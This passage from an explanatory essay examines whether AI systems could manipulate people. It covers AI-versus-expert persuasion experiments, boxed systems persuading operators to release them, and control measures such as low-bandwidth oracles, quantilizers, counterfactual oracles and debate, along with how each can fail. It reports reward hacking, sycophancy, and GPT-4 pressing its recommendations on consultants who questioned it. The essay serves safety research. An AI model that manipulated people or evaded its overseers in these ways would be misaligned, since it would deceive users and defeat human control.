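Nobody can test this thoroughly, because a vocabulary of 20,000 common words allows about $10^{43}$ strings of ten words, and people have tried hardly any of them. Caplan's confidence rests on a general view of how language works, that words mostly influence people through what they mean. That view is plausible, and it is a strong reason to doubt that a system could persuade any person of anything. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that smaller requests could succeed. For example, the right employee might well act on the ten-word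 message "Please pay the attached invoice before noon today. Thanks, Maria".

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has more evidence for his view, set out in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), that people are good at evaluating what others tell them and at rejecting what is false or would harm them. He draws on failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to a summary from the University of New England. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, it raised the obvious objection that people fall for financial scams and lies about vaccines. Mercier explains the success of at least some misconceptions, such as the belief that the Earth is flat, without assuming that people are credulous.

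In *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), Mercier warns that he knows little about language models, but he thinks the main obstacle to persuading people is their limited attention. He expects another thousand articles on a subject to change little, because nobody will read them. He estimates that fake news makes up at most 2% or 3% of what circulates on social networks, and that most of its readers already hold extreme views that it fits.

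Mercier accepts that people can change their minds. Many people in Western countries have become more favourable to gay marriage over the past 40 years, but this took a long public debate in which their friends, relatives and colleagues also made the arguments. He also thinks a brilliant philosopher would convert more readers by talking to each of them, because a book can't answer every reader's objections.

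An AI system can hold such conversations with anyone willing to talk to it. Mercier's evidence is therefore most reassuring about mass campaigns that push people to act against their interests. It is less reassuring about a long conversation that someone has agreed to have, and still less about a single victim whom the system can choose.

Minds also differ from one another, respond noisily and reveal only part of what goes on inside them, so even a very capable system could misjudge a stranger, whether or not the brain is chaotic. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, which they summarise in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that a superintelligent system could not count on persuading people and would risk detection by trying. In runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an open-source maintainer, who decides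 what code a public software project accepts, refused code that an AI agent urged him to accept.

All of this matters most when a plan depends on one particular person, and much less when the system can choose whom to approach.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

Researchers can compare existing systems with the best human persuaders, though these systems are far less capable than the ones in dispute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

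The first three experiments used the same kind of before-and-after ratings as Hackenburg's 2025 study of political conversations, this time on ten British policy positions. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included the top tenth of the 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A typical professional canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations.

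| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems did better than the human persuaders on all ten issues. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. This is good evidence that AI systems can persuade many people of some things. But about half of the opponents still did not support the position, even on an ordinary question of policy, so these systems were very far from being able to persuade any person of any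 claim. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already have more capable successors.

These results also bear on the argument from exceptional persuaders. Within a group, the standard deviation of people's persuasiveness was only about 0.7 points. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI systems. So there was no sign, in short text chats about policy, of a rare genius whom a machine could learn from. A leader who works on followers for years may have a talent that such chats can't reveal. But the AI systems' lead shows that the best human performance is not an upper limit.

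Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to work by text, and giving up a few pence is a small sacrifice.

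The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their views again. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading would be a problem for a political movement, which needs people to stay persuaded, but not for a fraudster.

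These were first attempts only in a limited sense. The AI systems usually knew nothing about the person beforehand, but researchers had told them to persuade with information because that had worked best in earlier trials on tens of thousands of other people. The systems could also adjust to the person's replies, typically about six per conversation. The experiments therefore don't show whether a general understanding of people could have replaced the earlier trials.

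### A hidden weakness or more information?

To find out why people lost, Hackenburg and colleagues first gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their gain of about one point in persuasiveness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

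The researchers also made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

If the AI had found secret triggers in the human mind, it should have been able to fit at least a short one into a 50-word message. The limits mainly reduced the information it gave, with factual claims falling from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each dropped by 11.8 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them.

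Across 13 groups of persuaders and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Individual conversations can still vary a lot when averages fit this closely, and the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. The limits also changed both the length and the speed of messages, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better. The debaters were apparently more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose claims more carefully or made better use of the rest of their writing.

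More information can persuade people for good or bad reasons. People may be responding sensibly if each claim adds a little to the case, or if a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters most to them. But they may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whether or not the arguments are any good. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. They did find that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

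The AI systems may have benefited from a familiar weakness, which is that people can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. A human speaker with enough prepared material can exploit this too. The experiment shows that an AI system can beat expert persuaders without finding an unknown weakness, but it can't rule out that such weaknesses exist, because nobody was looking for them.

A more capable system could not increase this advantage much just by writing more. Six replies of 294 words total about 1,800 words, which take more than seven minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. That is half of a 14-minute conversation, and the person also needs time to write. Further gains would have to come from longer conversations or better messages, and better messages would require the understanding of people that is in dispute.

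### Bribes, lies and useful help

The AI-box rules ban real bribes, but an actual AI system might have money or other things to offer. In 2025 a writer for a prediction-market website invited its users to talk him into a decision that he had promised to try very hard not to make. They tried cat pictures, bad ratings and threats. At the start he would have given himself about an 80% chance of holding out, but he gave in after a month. By then, users had pledged around $4,000 to charity, and one had sent him daily appeals and met him in person. Critics replied that this revealed his price but little about persuasion. That difference may not matter to anyone who only needs the decision.

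A lie can also work without exploiting any special weakness in the person who hears it. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* recounts how a well-dressed stranger told Mercier he was a doctor who was late for an urgent appointment and had left his wallet at home. Mercier gave him 20 euros for a taxi in exchange for a business card, but nobody answered when Mercier later called the number. Given what Mercier believed, lending the money was kind and fairly sensible. The stranger only needed a plausible story that Mercier could not check on the spot.

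A system's first attempt to manipulate a particular person may well build on many earlier attempts on other people. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, describes fraud and clickbait as brute-force attacks on the mind, which people discovered by trial and error on whole populations without understanding how anyone thinks. A language model that has read about these attacks might therefore succeed without the deep understanding that Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

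Useful help may be the hardest of these routes to guard against, because accepting it is often the right decision. A company may give an AI system access to more files because it did good work with the ones it had. A confined system that designs an effective medicine gives its operators a good reason to let it run the next trial. They may judge the medicine correctly but misjudge what the system will do with the extra access.

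## How can training and oversight limit the search?

Overseers can't retrain their own minds to resist manipulation, but they can often control what an AI system may send them, how hard it searches and what it is rewarded for. They can also use a second system to counter the first. Each measure restricts the optimiser but also prevents some useful work.

### Fewer possible messages

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so a message of $n$ bits has at most $2^n$ versions, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits. One person spending 30 seconds on each version could read them all in about four years of full-time work. Each extra bit doubles the time, so 30 bits would take about 4,300 years.

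Limiting the optimiser to fewer messages does little by itself against ordinary persuasion. In the earlier calculation for an optimiser that understood people perfectly, removing all but one in a trillion messages would only roughly halve the gain. The limit helps more against hidden weaknesses, because overseers can test every message beforehand and remove any that has a strange effect.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a low-bandwidth design for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one thing it could write would make people release it. In their design, the operators list answers they consider safe, and the oracle can only pick one.

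With 20 bits, an oracle could pick which of a million chemical compounds a laboratory should test first. It could not explain its choice, hold a conversation, translate a contract or write a useful program. Even the ten-word request to pay an invoice would take 143 bits if each word could be any of 20,000. The list it picks from may contain long texts, but people would have to write and check them all in advance.

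Even when each message is short, a series of them can have too many combinations for anyone to check. Five answers of 20 bits each make 100 bits, or about $10^{30}$ combinations. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the operators split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that may send five bits each. If the operators can't judge the first half until they have the second, each oracle may do best by sending half of a dangerous message. The operators have to check and reward the first answer before they ask for the second, and the reward must depend on that answer alone. Otherwise a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over several questions.

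A very short answer can still be harmful if it makes itself true. If an oracle names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and push up its price. The oracle is then rewarded for choosing the outcome instead of predicting it. Checking the list of answers for dangerous wording would not prevent this.

In *Universality and Security Amplification*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies a similar limit to the overseers. He worries that some argument might turn an honest overseer against the project. Adding more overseers does not help if they all fall for the same argument. He proposes breaking each large question into parts and giving each person only one part, so that nobody sees enough of the input for an attack to work.

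For this to work, the parts must be simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano measures the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that someone without bad intentions would produce $Q$ when asked for a random question. Half the time, this person picks a random part of a random larger question. If every question has 16 parts, a part is at least 1/32 as probable as all the questions that contain it put together. Suppose "When did it happen?" is part of 100 equally probable questions. It is then at least three times as probable as any one of them, and therefore simpler. A part that comes from only one question may be no simpler than the question itself.

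William Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, because each person handles only inputs from a limited set. Christiano feels fairly safe with a set of $10^8$ inputs (27 bits) and unsafe with $10^{30}$ (100 bits). He thinks testers could check the smaller set. He estimates that one person can write about 200,000 test questions a year, and that a deliberate search would probably find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions. These are intuitions that no experiment supports.

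Saunders estimates that the range from $10^8$ to $10^{30}$ corresponds to two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 10 to 38 words of typical English. The lengths are greater for typical English because it is predictable, so the longer lengths apply only if the system blocks unusual wording.

Limiting how much each person can read makes a group worse at some tasks, such as translation. If nobody may read a whole French sentence, the translators cannot use their feel for the language, and the translation gets worse. If the parts are even smaller, the group may no longer know French at all and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses as long as the group can still reason about anything and can safely consult outside experts.

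Saunders points out that this assumes a lot. If a person sees only inputs from a limited set, the overseers could record that person's reaction to each one and use the resulting table instead. The group therefore cannot do anything that a very large number of such tables could not do together. Much of what people know, including how to recognise a suspicious argument, may be lost when it is divided into pieces.

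Splitting helps most against an attack that depends on exact wording, because no one reads the whole phrase. It is less clear that it helps against a wrong but convincing argument, since someone eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. The group can also go wrong even when every member behaves well. For example, one member might describe what the user values and another might work out which action best serves that description, so that together they optimise for an imperfect account of the user's values. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* doubts that any single version of the wider scheme could meet all the requirements at once.

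### Less selection

Another approach lets a system send long messages but stops it from always choosing the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a design, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the replies that human staff would write. It ranks these by score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$.

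This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $h(a) \geq 0$ the harm it does, then

$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}, \quad\text{so}\quad \sum_a Q(a)h(a) \leq \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)h(a)$$

The right-hand sum is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. A quantilizer that chooses from the best 10% therefore does at most ten times that harm on average, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is probably fine, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

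Suppose the scores for staff replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and one reply in 10,000 is manipulative. The table shows the worst case, in which manipulative replies score highest.

| How the system chooses | Average gain in score | Share of manipulative replies, at most |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all replies | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At random from the best 10% | 3.5 points | 1 in 1,000 |
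| At random from the best 1% | 5.3 points | 1 in 100 |
| The best of a million | 9.7 points | All |

Choosing from the best 1% of replies gives more than half the gain of choosing the best of a million, and 99% of replies are still honest.

The protection depends on the trusted distribution. If 5% of staff replies were manipulative and these scored best, a quantilizer that chose from the best-scoring 5% would send only manipulative replies. The formula would still hold, but it would allow twenty times the original 5%, or 100%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this dependence with a model that has only five possible outputs. Optimising one flawed score raised true quality from 0.31 to 0.67, but further optimisation lowered it to 0.40. With another score, whose errors affected outputs that were already common, both optimisation and simple selection reduced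 true quality from the start.

Conversations are a further difficulty. If a quantilizer picks each of ten messages from the best 10%, a particular sequence can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be from the staff, which makes the bound useless. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer could instead choose among plans for the whole conversation, but to score them it would need a surrogate to predict the person's replies.

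Carey (2019) found in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization gives the best guarantee only when the score tends to overrate actions. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, imitating people is safer. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, including a pinball game in which a player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Systems that maximised the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation on only one task and did somewhat worse than it on the other two.

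Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limited optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. Training a system to limit its optimisation is also an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. A developer can easily have a language model draft 100 replies and pick one of the best ten at random, but picking from the best millionth would require millions of drafts.

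A 20-bit limit allows about as much selection as a quantilizer that chooses from the best millionth, because a 20-bit number is enough to identify the best draft in an agreed list of a million random ones. The two differ in what people can check, since a million long drafts are harder to read than a million short answers.

Some alignment researchers think that none of these limits corrects the main mistake, which is to build a system whose goal is to find whatever a grader rates highest. A bookkeeper who wants the accounts to be right and one who wants the auditor to approve them do much the same work as beginners. As they get better, the second learns that the auditor skips long tables and trusts round numbers, and starts to write accounts accordingly. A more careful auditor would make this harder but would not change the bookkeeper's goal.

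The argument also applies when the grader is a formula or a simulated committee of wise people, because a wide enough search will probably find plans that the grader overrates. The argument concerns what the finished system optimises for, so developers may still use ratings in training, provided the system learns to optimise for good work and not for high ratings.

This is a good reason not to make approval a system's goal, but it does little to help developers avoid that outcome. They cannot easily tell the two bookkeepers apart while the auditor judges well, and training on flawed ratings rewards the second one more. The danger also depends on how wide the search is. Someone who considers five plans for a day out and picks the one that sounds best is unlikely to be harmed much by their own bad judgement.

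### No reward for influence

A system has less incentive to influence people if training does not reward it for doing so. The simplest measure is to leave clicks, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings out of the training reward. OpenAI had added a reward based on such ratings in the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for sycophancy. Without these signals, developers lose a cheap and plentiful source of information about what users find helpful. They could ask users a week later whether the advice worked, but this would be slower and many users would not reply. Paid raters have less reason to favour flattery because they are not judging advice about their own plans, but they share other weaknesses with users.

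Developers can also reward a system only for immediate results. A system that gets no reward for what happens next month has no incentive to spend this month winning someone's trust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that short-sighted training combined with feedback from an overseer can prevent some exploits that take several steps. But this combination does not stop a system from influencing people in ways that bring immediate reward.

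Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead tried to measure influence and penalise it. Since a recommender can raise engagement by changing its users, they judged each recommendation by three sets of preferences and trained the recommender to maximise the sum

$$E\big[\,r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u^{\text{rnd}}_t)\,\big]$$

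$r$ is how much the user would value the item, $u_t$ are the user's present preferences, $u_0$ are their initial preferences, and $u^{\text{rnd}}_t$ are those they would have developed by seeing random items. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much $u_0$ and $u^{\text{rnd}}_t$ count.

Suppose someone who used to watch cooking videos now prefers angry political ones. An angry video might score 9 by their present preferences but only 2 by each of the other two, for a total of 13 with equal weights. A cooking video that scores 6 on all three totals 18, so the recommender shows the cooking video.

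The table gives results for 1,000 simulated sessions. Two recommenders maximised engagement, one considering only the next choice and the other planning for the long term. The third also planned for the long term, but with the new objective.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Next choice only | Long term | Long term, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
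| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it showed people items they would originally have found worthless. The new objective largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the ordinary long-term recommender, and few companies would accept that loss voluntarily. The recommender that looked only at the next choice also shifted people's preferences, though less than the long-term recommender did.

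All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit a long-term recommender. Real preferences also change for good reasons. A recommender that introduced someone to chess might receive the same penalty as one that made them angry, because neither change would have come from the person's old preferences or a random feed.

The method also needs a way to simulate people, which an optimiser lacks. To estimate how a new recommender would change people before anyone uses it, the researchers train a model of users on past behaviour and run the recommender on that model. The same model could work equally well for finding the recommendations that change people most.

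Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design removes the reward for influence without modelling anyone. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the operators hide the answer from everyone, wait to see what happens, and let an automatic system score the prediction. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and the operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

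$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer $o$ stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and $S$ measures how close $o$ came to the true value $F$. Since the oracle earns nothing from an answer that people read, it has no reason to manipulate them, however clever it is and however long the answer.

The oracle therefore predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted amount. So a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but remained wrong when people read them.

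This method works only for questions whose answers a machine can check later. To ask whether a treatment works, the operators must be willing to test it whenever the oracle's answer stays hidden. They also can't put the same question to another oracle on those occasions, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Such an oracle could forecast prices or experimental results, but it could not learn to give good advice on a question that nobody will ever settle.

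### An opponent on the person's side

Unlike the measures so far, which weaken the optimiser, debate leaves it at full strength and gives the person an equally strong helper. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns arguing before a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training maximises each system's chance of winning. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

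The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Christiano tested this with a picture game, which Saunders quotes. One player says that a picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and the other denies it. They argue about smaller and smaller details until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. A liar has to defend a false claim at every level, while the honest player only needs to find one claim that fails. Christiano played three rounds and thought the honest player could win quite easily.

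Debate could also help when an AI persuader makes more claims than a person has time to check, because an opponent can check them all and point to the worst one.

The claim about lies may fail when an argument is long. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions, and a dishonest player could build an argument with so many steps that the honest player knew it was wrong but could not find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note a related theoretical problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The original proposal assumed an honest player who could simulate an exponential number of steps, but no computer can run the $2^{100}$ steps that a problem of size 100 might need. They designed new rules under which the honest player needs only a polynomial number, such as $100^2$, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.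 Their result covers formal problems and assumes that the judge follows the rules.

In early experiments with human judges, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about a long text, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The paper's own debates, which were longer and let judges ask questions, did help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with strong existing opinions on COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical, to judge factual claims about it. Some saw two AI systems debate a claim, while others heard a single AI consultant argue for one side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a consultation. Consultation also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

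That is a useful gain, but the judges still got 30% of the claims wrong. As with raters, the dangerous mistakes are the ones most judges share, because a debater could learn which lies reliably win.

Training a large system this way would require far more judgements than people can provide, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about relying on AI judges. Among judges based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after a debate, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and from 84.4% to 76.6% after a consultation. In another comparison, debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% among AI judges that started with mostly correct views, but lowered it from 13% to 8% among those that started with mostly wrong ones. These judges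 seem to have used the debate to confirm their existing views. Panels of different models did better, and benefited from discussing the case among themselves.

Debate also offers little protection against an input strange enough to bypass a judge's reasoning. If such a phrase existed, both debaters would have an incentive to use it, and a refutation would not help a judge who had stopped weighing arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that before relying on debate, a developer would have to show that the system has become good at debating, that doing well implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest once in use, and that the work it is used for can tolerate occasional errors. The sketch treats these as open research problems.

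Many people now check an AI system's work by questioning the system itself. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports that Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the model's replies.

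When the consultants asked for justification or pointed out problems, GPT-4 often defended its recommendation more strongly. It first offered more statistics. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but did not change its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own reliability, to logic and to their working relationship.

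This arrangement resembles the consultant in the COVID-19 experiment, because one system both gives the answer and argues for it. Each objection also reveals what the person still doubts, so checking by conversation lets the system query the person. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using a separate AI system to criticise the answers, which amounts to an informal debate.

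The study is limited as evidence about today's AI systems because GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models have sometimes had the opposite fault of giving in to any objection. Walsh also does not report how often the model's replies led consultants to accept a wrong answer. More statistics, if true, may be what a person who asks for justification needs.

### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, whether this is the system's objective or just its effect. The ban applies only if the system leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit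 people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

A chatbot that talked employees into paying false invoices would fairly clearly fall under the ban. A recommender that gradually changed its users' opinions would be a much harder case, because someone would have to show what those users would otherwise have decided and what harm followed. A chatbot that persuades people with a long list of claims, some of them unintentionally wrong, would probably fall outside the ban.

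Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company then has to review its safeguards before it releases the model. The commitment is voluntary, and the company itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold.

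In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, where it had been one of four tracked categories of risk. The highest level in that category described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. These measures can catch a customer who runs a propaganda campaign, but they do not require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before release.

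None of these rules directly covers the data and simulators that make up for missing trials. The AI Act regulates what a system does to people once it is on the market or in use. It exempts systems built only for scientific research, as well as testing before a product goes on sale, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A company could therefore build a model of its customers, search it for the messages that work best, and come under the ban only when it used those messages in a harmful way. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns what a model can do when it interacts with people. The network that Dezfouli and colleagues used to steer players' choices had at most ten cells and could not talk to anyone, so it would never reach that threshold.

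European data protection law comes closer to limiting the search. It requires a legal basis for using personal data, and it lets people object to profiling for direct marketing. But it does not apply to anonymous data, which is often all an optimiser needs. The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive learned from the conversations of thousands of strangers, and personal details added very little.

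A ban on such models of people would be hard to write. Companies need much the same data to learn which products people like, and Carroll and colleagues need a model of users to calculate their penalty. Li and Yin used one search method both to make people's decisions less fair and to make them more accurate, changing only the target. A regulator who inspected only the model of people could not have told which purpose it served.
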